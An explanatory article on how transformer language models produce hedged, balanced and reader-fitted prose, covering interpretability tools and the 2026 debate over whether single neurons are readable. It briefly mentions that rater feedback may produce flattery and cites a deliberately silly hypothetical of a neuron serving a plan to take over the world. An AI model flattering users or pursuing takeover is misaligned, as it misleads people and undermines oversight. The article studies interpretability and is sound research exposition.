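# How transformer networks produce nuanced prose: what has been found inside them

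## What needs explaining, and how a transformer writes a sentence

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one token based on the scores, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Nearly all current chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use a type of network called a transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers that multiply and add long lists of numbers. Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights.

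That description doesn't obviously account for tact. Yet these systems often produce prose that expresses doubt, gives more than one side of a question and varies with the person asking. Nobody can yet explain in full how the weights produce it, but researchers can record every number a model computes on the way to a word, change some of them and see what happens to the text.

### Hedging, balance and fit

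"Nuance" is too loose a word to go looking for inside a network. It covers at least three behaviours that an observer can tell apart: hedging, balance between views, and fit to the reader. Suppose a woman writes to a chat model at two in the morning that she has found a lump on her neck, cannot stop thinking about it, and doesn't know whether to call a doctor or wait. The model might answer:

> That sounds like a long night. A lump in the neck is usually a swollen gland, and this one may go down by itself within two weeks. Some people would wait, since glands often swell with a cold, while others would book an appointment now, since a doctor can check it in a few minutes and waiting is hard. If it is growing, or still there after two weeks, please see a doctor.

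The hedges are "usually" and "may", words that weaken a claim. The two sentences that begin "Some people" and "Others" provide the balance, each with a reason. The opening remark suits the reader, as do the use of "swollen gland" instead of the textbook term "lymphadenopathy" and the placing of the reassuring fact before the warning.

Any of these can be lost while the others remain. If "usually" became "always" and "may" became "will", the reply would promise too much but still sound kind. Without the sentence about booking now, it would be one-sided but still hedged. A version for a doctor might read "probably reactive lymphadenopathy; examine now or review in two weeks", which keeps the hedge and both options but drops everything meant for a frightened person.

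These behaviours are measured differently too. For hedging, researchers can compare how sure the wording sounds with how often the claims turn out to be right. A close match is called calibration. For balance, they can ask the same question from opposing points of view, and for fit, they can keep the question the same and change who asks it. The behaviours can also conflict. A model that fits its answer too closely to its reader ends up agreeing with her, which makes the answer less balanced.

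### From one token to the next

Suppose the reply so far ends with "and this one". The next token might be "may", "will", "should" or "is", and the model computes the probability of each at the last token, "one". In this kind of transformer, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text so far, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

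The model first replaces the token with a list of numbers, its embedding, from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is easy to study, the list has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. In Gaperon, a more recent model, it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Some designs add a code for the token's position at this point, and others introduce position later. In both cases, the list at "one" doesn't yet hold anything about necks or sleepless nights, because the word would get the same embedding in a recipe.

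From here on, every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

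Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several units called heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), and a head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It does so in steps:

1. From the stream at "one" the head computes a short list of numbers, the query. From the stream at each token up to and including "one" it computes another, the key.
2. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The weights sum to one.
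3. The head computes a third list for each token, the value, and averages the values according to the weights.
4. It transforms the average and adds the result to the stream at "one".

In this way, one head could bring over "lump", which fixes what "this one" refers to, and another could bring over something from the user's remark that she cannot stop thinking about it. Nobody has traced this sentence; the example only illustrates what heads can do. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is determined separately from what it copies from them, so a head can draw on a token because of one property and copy another.

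The feed-forward part works only on the current position and takes no input from other tokens (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, or about 3,000 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers the same length as the stream) in proportion to its response. A neuron can therefore respond to a nuance such as "a claim about health, made to someone anxious" only after attention has put both facts into the current position's stream.

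After the last layer, the model multiplies the finished stream, number by number, with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds up the products. The total is that token's score, or logit. Since the finished stream is a sum, the logit is one too, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to split it up:

logit of "may" = (embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs) · (vector for "may")

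A researcher can therefore calculate each layer's direct contribution to "may" as a separate term. The full account is more complicated because a normalisation step rescales the stream along the way, and each layer also acts indirectly, through what later layers compute from its output.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose that "will" has logit 2, "may" has logit 1, and everything else scores so low that it drops out:

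P(may) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27

Now let some layer add a vector to the stream that raises the logit of "may" by 2 and leaves "will" where it was:

P(may) = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.73

Only the difference between the logits matters. A vector that raised both logits by 2 would change nothing, so a vector that makes the wording more cautious has to raise the logit of "may" relative to its rivals. The vector need not be specific to "may". Researchers use the term "direction" for a pattern across many activation values that represents one property, such as doubt or informality. A direction for doubt could raise "may", "probably" and "seems" together.

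The system then picks a token. The two usual methods are to sample in proportion to the probabilities or to take the most probable token every time (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). If the system always takes the top token, the added vector turns "will" into "may" on every run. If it samples, the vector shifts the odds, and the effect adds up over a whole reply, so a modest push on a few logits is enough to change the style of the text. If a reply had five such choices and they were independent, which real ones are not, the chance that it contained no "may" would be 21% without the vector and about 0.1% with it.

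Once "may" is added to the text, the model repeats the cycle, and attention at later positions can draw on "may" as on any other token. An early hedge can therefore affect a much later sentence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate, across layers and positions. So the model has no separate store for a draft or a plan. Anything it prepares ahead of the words must be in the residual streams, where researchers can look for it.

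### What attention adds

Neural language models are older than attention. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, gave every word a learned vector, joined the vectors of the last few words end to end, and passed the result through a feed-forward network that predicted the next word. Earlier words, outside this window, had no influence on the prediction. With a window of five words, the prediction after "and this one" could not depend on the earlier mention of the lump.

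In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) tested how much of that weakness came from the design and how much from the small computers of 2003. They rebuilt the old feed-forward network with 16 layers and modern training methods, then compared it with a transformer of the same size, about 148 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is left guessing between. On Wikipedia text, the original design scored 216, the rebuilt one 31.7 and the transformer 25.0. When they cut the context to fewer than twenty tokens, the rebuilt network did better than the transformer.

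The gap appeared on LAMBADA, a test made of passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context. The transformer got 30.60% of the words right and the feed-forward network 0.40%. On control passages that didn't require the wider context, the scores were close, at 35.84% and 30.46%. The feed-forward network had some information about distant text, because Sun and Iyyer gave it weighted averages of the earlier words alongside the 15 most recent ones. Those averages were evidently no substitute for retrieving the particular word that mattered. These models are small by today's standards, and the exact figures have only historical interest, but the reason for the gap is structural. When a model replies to a worried user, the words that call for care may be hundreds of tokens back.

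### Why the approximation theorem does not explain tact

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved that a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. If tactful writing is some function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token, then some network can approximate it, and all this detail might seem unnecessary.

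That is correct, but the theorem applies equally to a function that produces tactless replies. The theorem supplies no method for finding the weights, and Hornik and colleagues leave open how many units a given accuracy requires. It also concerns only the input a network receives, so adding units can't give a fixed-window model access to words outside its window. Switching to transformers doesn't repair the argument. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for them in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, and it holds for tactful and tactless transformers alike.

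Another theorem in the 1989 paper shows that a network with *n* hidden units can exactly reproduce any list of *n* inputs with arbitrary outputs. Such a network amounts to a lookup table. It could get every sentence in its training text right and still produce nonsense when given a new message, as the message about the lump almost certainly is.

Hornik and colleagues concluded more confidently that the theorem showed the successes of neural networks were not flukes. They attributed failures to inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Their conclusion is a fair reply to the suspicion, common at the time, that networks could represent only a narrow class of functions, but it leaves learning unexplained. They remarked that an earlier theorem of Kolmogorov's "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications", and the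 same is true of their own result, though for a different reason. Explaining tact requires identifying which of the many possible functions training selected, and which parts of the network carry it out.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the longer stage, and its principle has changed little since 2003. Bengio and colleagues ran their network over a large text and, at each word, slightly adjusted the weights involved in the prediction to make the actual next word more probable. They explained that the network learns more than memorised phrases because words that play similar roles end up with similar vectors. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also gives a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room". Developers now do the same with tokens and vastly more text, including letters of condolence, clinical notes, legal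 opinions and quarrels on forums. In all of these, the next word depends partly on who is writing to whom and how sure the writer is. A model that represents those things should predict better, which is a reason to expect such representations inside it but doesn't prove that they exist. Pretraining produces a base model, which might well continue the message about the lump with a second worried message, since that often comes next on a forum.

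Post-training turns the base model into one that answers users. Developers first train it on example conversations in which people or other models have written the kind of reply the developers want. Then they have the model produce replies, collect ratings of them from people or other models, and adjust the weights to make replies like the well-rated ones more probable. The resulting model writes in the voice of one character, usually called the Assistant. Because post-training starts from the pretrained weights, it can draw on whatever the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have also measured which words post-training makes more frequent. The ratings are an obvious candidate for the origin of both hedged, considerate prose and flattery, because raters may like both.

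### The tools and what each can prove

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. The tools of this field either describe activations or change them.

A probe is a simple formula that reads a property off the activations. In the crudest version, a researcher averages the activations over many texts about cats and subtracts the average over other texts. The difference is the direction for "cat", and new activations that point far along it count as being about cats. If a probe works on texts that were not used to build it, the information is present at that layer in a form that is easy to extract. An overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the direction is only as good as the texts used to compute it. A probe also cannot show whether any later layer uses the information.

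That requires the researcher to intervene. Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model writes, as in the example with "may". Ablation means subtracting the activations' component along a direction and leaving the rest unchanged. If the text changes in the expected way, the direction affects the output, at least for those prompts and at that strength.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces candidate features. It is trained to split each set of activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token. The graph is an approximation for a single prompt, and its arrows are hypotheses that researchers need to check by intervention.

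These methods raised great hopes after 2023, but those hopes have since faded. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" was also active on text with no logical connection to religion, and different teams found different features in the same model. Three papers from 2026 show more precisely how a feature's label can mislead.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that represent a particular language, such as Portuguese, in the model Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the features that were active on every one of 100 sentences in that language, but nearly all of these were also active on strings of random tokens. Many respond to things like punctuation and white space. Excluding the features that were active on random tokens left fewer than five per language. When Wong and colleagues ablated the top two, the model got worse at predicting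 text in that language and hardly changed on the others. Ablating the English features had almost no effect, perhaps because the model spreads English over many features that also serve general concepts.

A feature's label needs to be tested against a control text and, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), at more than one dose. The paper's main example is a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on passages like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". When asked questions such as whether it was sentient, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Adding a moderate dose of the feature's direction reduced this to 34.4%, and the model instead wrote like a brooding philosopher pondering the nature of thought. At twice that dose, the disclaimers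 disappeared. If the direction simply stood for disclaimers, adding more of it should not have removed them.

Part of this was the model breaking down, since only 12 of 96 answers at the moderate dose were free of heavy repetition. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a disclaimer feature, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share with a chatty "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as before. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other clean switch of this kind. The finding is a good reason to test feature labels at several strengths, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

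In the same paper, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, and asked for a tomato soup recipe. The recipe stayed intact when they suppressed any one feature, but when they suppressed all three at once, some recipes kept their headings and lost their content, with strings like "Vc. 100+" where the ingredients should have been. Such placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions. A feature whose ablation changes nothing may therefore still be doing work that other features can take over. And since any large push does some damage, a steering result means little without random directions for comparison.

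*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a study of GPT-2 small by an independent researcher, examines how much the model uses information that can be detected inside it. The prompts were sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder yielded at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one. The ten features that Munigety tested were perfect detectors, but the test was easy because the contrasting prompts did not contain the name at all. The features had only weak causal effects. Ablating a name's feature cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on average, out of about 3.7. If only the two names compete, that lowers the right name's probability from 0.98 to just over 0.95.

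The model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly when fifteen such features were ablated together. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways. That may be right, but the figure is limited evidence for it. Each feature is specific to one name, so the ablation probably removed only one or two features relevant to any given prompt. Munigety's test with rephrased prompts is more informative. The features were almost as active as before, but the effect of ablating them fell by half, from 0.89 logits to 0.42. Among the ten features, the most selective also tended to have the smallest effects (a correlation of −0.56), though ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

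A successful intervention therefore shows that a component contributes, but not that researchers have found the whole cause. Much of what the activations hold may also have no readable label yet. Munigety's full autoencoder accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the activations at the position where GPT-2 picks the name, and the fifteen name features accounted for 31%. Those percentages measure how much of the activations the features describe, not how much of the answer they cause.

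## What single feed-forward neurons respond to

Researchers can study a transformer's own neurons instead of the features of a sparse autoencoder. These neurons make up its feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of its weights. If each neuron had a readable meaning, researchers could look up which ones make a sentence more cautious, without training a second network. For years most of the field thought this was hopeless, but a dispute in late 2026 reopened the question.

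### A layer as a memory

Each neuron stores two lists of numbers, both as long as the residual stream. One is its key, *k*. The model multiplies each number in the key by the matching number in the current stream, *x*, and adds up the products. The total, written *k*·*x*, is large when the stream contains the pattern in the key. With *k* = (1, 0, 2) and *x* = (3, 5, 0.5), the total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. A simple function *f* then turns the total into the neuron's activation, reducing negative totals to zero or close to it and leaving large positive ones nearly unchanged.

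The neuron's other list is its value, *v*, the fixed vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. A whole layer therefore adds

output = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x)vₙ

A neuron's key and value are weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends, whereas attention computes its keys and values anew from each text. The feed-forward layer therefore resembles a memory, in which training has stored a set of patterns and what to add to the stream when each one appears.

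Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students read the passages and noted any recurring patterns, finding at least one for each of the 160 neurons. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, and one neuron responded to passages that ended in "substitutes". In the higher layers, they more often concerned meaning, and one neuron responded to passages about television shows.

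The values could also be interpreted by multiplying each one with the stored vector of every token, which ranks the vocabulary by how much the neuron raises each token's logit. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token matched the next token in the neuron's top passage in up to about 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above chance.

Even this early work didn't support the idea that each neuron has one meaning. The students noted an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. And in about two-thirds of cases, the top token in a layer's output, which blends the contributions of its neurons, was not the top token for any single neuron in that layer.

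A year later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked more closely at the values, this time in GPT-2 as well. The tokens at the top of a value's ranking often shared a theme, such as food and drink. The researchers also chose ten neurons whose values promoted harmless, polite vocabulary and kept them switched on while GPT-2 wrote, which reduced the measured toxicity of its text by almost half. So a handful of neurons can change the manner of a text, at least when researchers keep them on artificially. In ordinary use, a neuron is active only when its key matches the input.

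### How three neurons can produce a hedge

The reply to the woman with the lump might contain the sentence "It is ___ nothing serious", with either "perhaps" or "certainly" in the gap. The table shows three invented neurons. The effect per unit is the product of the neuron's value and the stored vector for "perhaps", minus the product of the same value and the stored vector for "certainly".

| What the neuron responds to | Activation | Effect per unit on the logit gap | Total effect |
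|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of symptoms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A question from someone without medical training | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A claim about something the speaker has not seen | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Together they widen the gap in favour of "perhaps" by 1.5 logits. The odds of "perhaps" against "certainly" rise by a factor of *e* to the power of 1.5, or about 4.5. If the two words started level and nothing else competed, "perhaps" would go from 50% to 82%. (This leaves out the rescaling of the stream and whatever later layers do.)

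One neuron in the table responds to a topic, another to a kind of reader and another to the speaker not knowing something. None stands for tact or even for doubt, and each would also contribute somewhat to many other words. A researcher who ablated the strongest neuron would still find a gap of 0.5, which puts "perhaps" at 62%, and might wrongly conclude that the neuron hardly mattered. To explain the hedge, the researcher needs both a reliable description of each neuron and the sum of their contributions.

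### Why neurons looked unreadable

Early attempts to get such descriptions went badly. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, from passages on which the neuron was active, and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. A poor prediction could mean that the neuron had no single meaning, that GPT-4 had missed the meaning, or that a short explanation wasn't enough.

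Most researchers favoured the idea that neurons had no single meaning, because they already knew of neurons that seemed to have several unrelated ones, which they call polysemanticity. In the standard example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how two neurons could represent five concepts. "Dog" might be 0.5 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B, while "apple" is 1 on A and 0.5 on B. Concepts that occur together can be confused with another concept. If "heart" were 0.5 on both neurons, "dog" and "heart" together would add up to the code for "apple". The scheme can still work if most concepts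 are absent from most texts, because such collisions are then rare.

Under this hypothesis, a single neuron will respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, and studying it more closely won't reveal a common theme. Neuron A is active for dogs, apples and hearts because the model has to represent them somewhere, and many other groupings were possible. Sparse autoencoders are appealing because researchers designed them to recover the separate concepts from these combinations.

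### The case for readable neurons

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence, much of which he had helped produce. Before joining Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, he co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started OpenAI's neuron-explaining project.

Cammarata now says the famous neuron responds to V shapes, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car have in common. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron is also active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata blames the earlier reading partly on poor tools. He also thinks the model's design made its last layer unusually messy. In newer image models of the same size and trained on the same data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy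 to interpret.

He doesn't claim that every neuron has exactly one meaning. He calls the exceptions recursive generalisation, meaning that during training a neuron develops new responses from those it already has. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these responses would think they were unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that look like random characters. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

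Cammarata tested superposition directly by cutting one layer of the image model from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things in one neuron, a shortage this severe should make the neurons very hard to interpret. All ten remained readable and only became broader. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

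This tested a real prediction of superposition, and the result counts against it. But the layer detects curves and circles, which appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition is supposed to help with features that seldom occur together, so a fairer test would limit the capacity of a layer that handles rare features, which language models have in large numbers.

### What the percentages count

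Cammarata offers preliminary figures for language models. He judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer and larger model from Alibaba, the essay counts "poles" instead of neurons. According to its estimates, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

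A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In GPT-2, negative activations are close to zero and hardly matter. Most current models use a different kind of neuron, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) summarise as "gate × up" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Such a neuron makes two comparisons with the stream. The first, the gate, determines whether the neuron does much. The second, "up", can be positive or negative, and the neuron's activation is the product of the gate and "up". When the gate is open, a positive "up" therefore adds the neuron's value to the stream and a negative one subtracts it. The two poles can have different jobs, so Cammarata describes each separately. A neuron with one clear job at each pole would count as two successes, even though someone who looked at the whole neuron would find two meanings.

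As thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Both the model and the standard differ. In 2023, a neuron passed if a short explanation predicted more than half of the variation in its activations. Cammarata's neurons pass if they have one main function, and a neuron can meet that standard even if its activations are hard to predict.

In the essay, Cammarata describes a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He writes that neurons for a feeling or social cue of this kind are "some of the most common we've found". If he is right, a language model has many components that respond to the feelings and social cues a considerate reply depends on. But he gives no count, and a neuron that is active on passages about smugness may not influence how the model words its reply to a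 smug person.

### Objections and further tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

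The complaint about definitions is serious because it is easy to find a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, unintentionally gives an example. It invents a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and then reveals that Italy produces them all. But Italy also produces shoes and furniture, so the label would be credible only if it correctly predicted whether the neuron responded to those.

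Cammarata's essay answers part of this. He would count a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the grouping reflects what the network treats as similar. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron, and superposition was the discouraging answer because it made the grouping arbitrary. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the network is impossible to understand. It doesn't help much if you want to rely on a neuron's label, since a minor meaning may be the one that is active in an unusual conversation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

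Goodfire's promised technical paper came out on 10 November. In it, Tigges and colleagues call neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". They group a neuron's uses into modes and allow a neuron to have more than one. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions and test their descriptions by predicting when a neuron will be active, which is the kind of check the Italian neuron would need.

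"Sparse" here means that few neurons matter at any one token. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping the most active neurons in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, summarises the result. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its feed-forward layers into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them at each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. (An expert that is always on stayed intact.)

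Because most tokens in a text are easy to predict, the average error could barely change even if the model got much worse at choices such as the one between "may" and "will".

Since that result came from a single model, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed at each token went up, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The number matters more than the share for explaining a particular hedge. The table above had only three rows, but one for a real hedge in a large model might need thousands, even if every row were readable.

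Researchers outside Goodfire were already returning to neurons before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. They then traced circuits, the chains of components that lead to an output, directly through the neurons. This weakens one practical reason for training a sparse autoencoder, though it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

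The most helpful evidence on neurons' meanings comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The study examined what a neuron adds to the model's output, while most earlier work had examined only what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

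That neuron's key matches unrelated texts, and its value does the same sensible thing for each. Someone who reads only the passages that activate it will see no pattern. So both sides can be partly right, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated inputs and still do one intelligible thing at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Nobody has yet done the same study for hedges or kind words.

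None of these results removes a further worry of Nanda's. He accepts that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does but thinks a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the point is sound. It also applies to tact, since every label in the table of three neurons was correct but none mentioned caution. Other critics were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

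On the evidence so far, Cammarata is probably right about the cat-and-car neuron, and the later papers make it hard to keep dismissing neurons as hopeless to interpret. His 90% figure is much less well supported, because it is a preliminary estimate and depends on where he draws the line between a related offshoot and a separate meaning.

### When "fire" is praise

Cammarata also reports that features from sparse autoencoders respond to a wider range of inputs than the original neurons do, and he suspects that the autoencoders themselves create much of what they appear to find. That may be true in general, but a 2026 study of slang, using careful controls, found features for register, the level of formality or familiarity in language, which a model has to recognise before it can fit its prose to a reader.

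This is difficult because slang often uses ordinary words. "Fire" is a disaster in a sentence about London 300 years ago and a compliment in "That movie was straight fire". *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) builds its test entirely from words like this. Each word appears in both its slang and ordinary senses, so a feature that responds only to the word itself cannot distinguish them.

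Both uses of "fire" start from the same embedding, and Kialy and colleagues measured at the word itself, so the model could tell the two uses apart only by earlier words, such as "movie" and "straight".

The researchers studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a post-trained model from Google, in English, Hebrew and Russian. They collected 2,835 examples of 130 English words, 4,527 examples of 18 Hebrew words and 1,259 examples of 15 Russian words. GPT-4o-mini labelled each example as slang or literal, with a precision of at least 0.92 in every language. A ready-made sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into 131,072 features at both layer 9 and layer 20.

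For every feature, Kialy and colleagues computed how often it was active on slang uses minus how often it was active on literal ones. No feature picked out all of the slang and nothing else. When the most precise feature they describe, at layer 20, was active, the token was slang 96.6% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of the slang tokens. Others were active on more than 85% of the slang but also on many literal uses. The researchers conclude that the model has no single "slang neuron" and spreads the information over many partly overlapping features.

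The researchers listed the 100 features most associated with slang in each language and found that most were on only one language's list. At layer 20, 210 features appeared on one list, 30 on two, and 10 on all three. Layer 9 was nearly the same, with 9 features on all three lists. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the comparison. The shuffled lists had 0.74 features in common on average and never more than 7, so the overlap they found is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

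Kialy and colleagues also describe the core as geometrically coherent, meaning that its features have similar directions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the average similarity at layer 20 was 0.152, nearly eight times the typical similarity between a core feature and a random one. However, 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, close to a right angle, so the ten features are only slightly aligned and far from being copies of one "informality" direction.

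The researchers matched the ambiguous words but not the sentences around them. People who call a film "fire" probably write more casually in general, so some of the shared features may respond to the casual text around the word rather than to its slang sense. Such features would still be relevant to how a model suits its reader, since a casual message suggests the kind of reply its writer would like.

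Steering supports the broader interpretation. When Kialy and colleagues steered the model with the shared features, its output became more or less formal in all three languages. The effect also carried over to six languages that were not used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai, Amharic and Georgian. Features that only represented slang words in English, Hebrew and Russian could not have this effect. Japanese, for instance, marks formality largely through verb endings, which have no counterpart in the English examples. The features must therefore act on something more general than vocabulary, which later layers use to produce the right forms for each language. Which neurons are responsible is still unknown, because the autoencoder describes the residual stream, where the contributions of all earlier neurons and attention heads are already mixed.

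## Which words change when a model becomes an assistant

The Gemma model with the shared slang features had already been through post-training, so that study can't show which stage of training produced them. To separate the stages, researchers compare a post-trained model with its base model. In the simplest comparison, they take an answer by the post-trained model and check which of its words the base model would also have chosen, which doesn't require looking inside either model.

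### Ranking an assistant's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made this comparison one token at a time:

1. The post-trained model answers a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer up to that point, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The researchers rank the vocabulary by those probabilities and look up the token that the post-trained model chose.

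A position counts as unshifted if the token ranks first, because the base model would have picked the same one. It counts as marginal if the token ranks second or third, and as shifted if the token ranks lower.

For the invented reply about the lump, a base model given "A lump in the neck is usually a swollen" would probably also rank "gland" first. At the start of the reply, it might predict another paragraph of the worried message, so the "That" of "That sounds like a long night" could rank much lower.

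Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 questions through Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Across the three pairs of models they compared, the shifted share ranged from about 5% to 8%.

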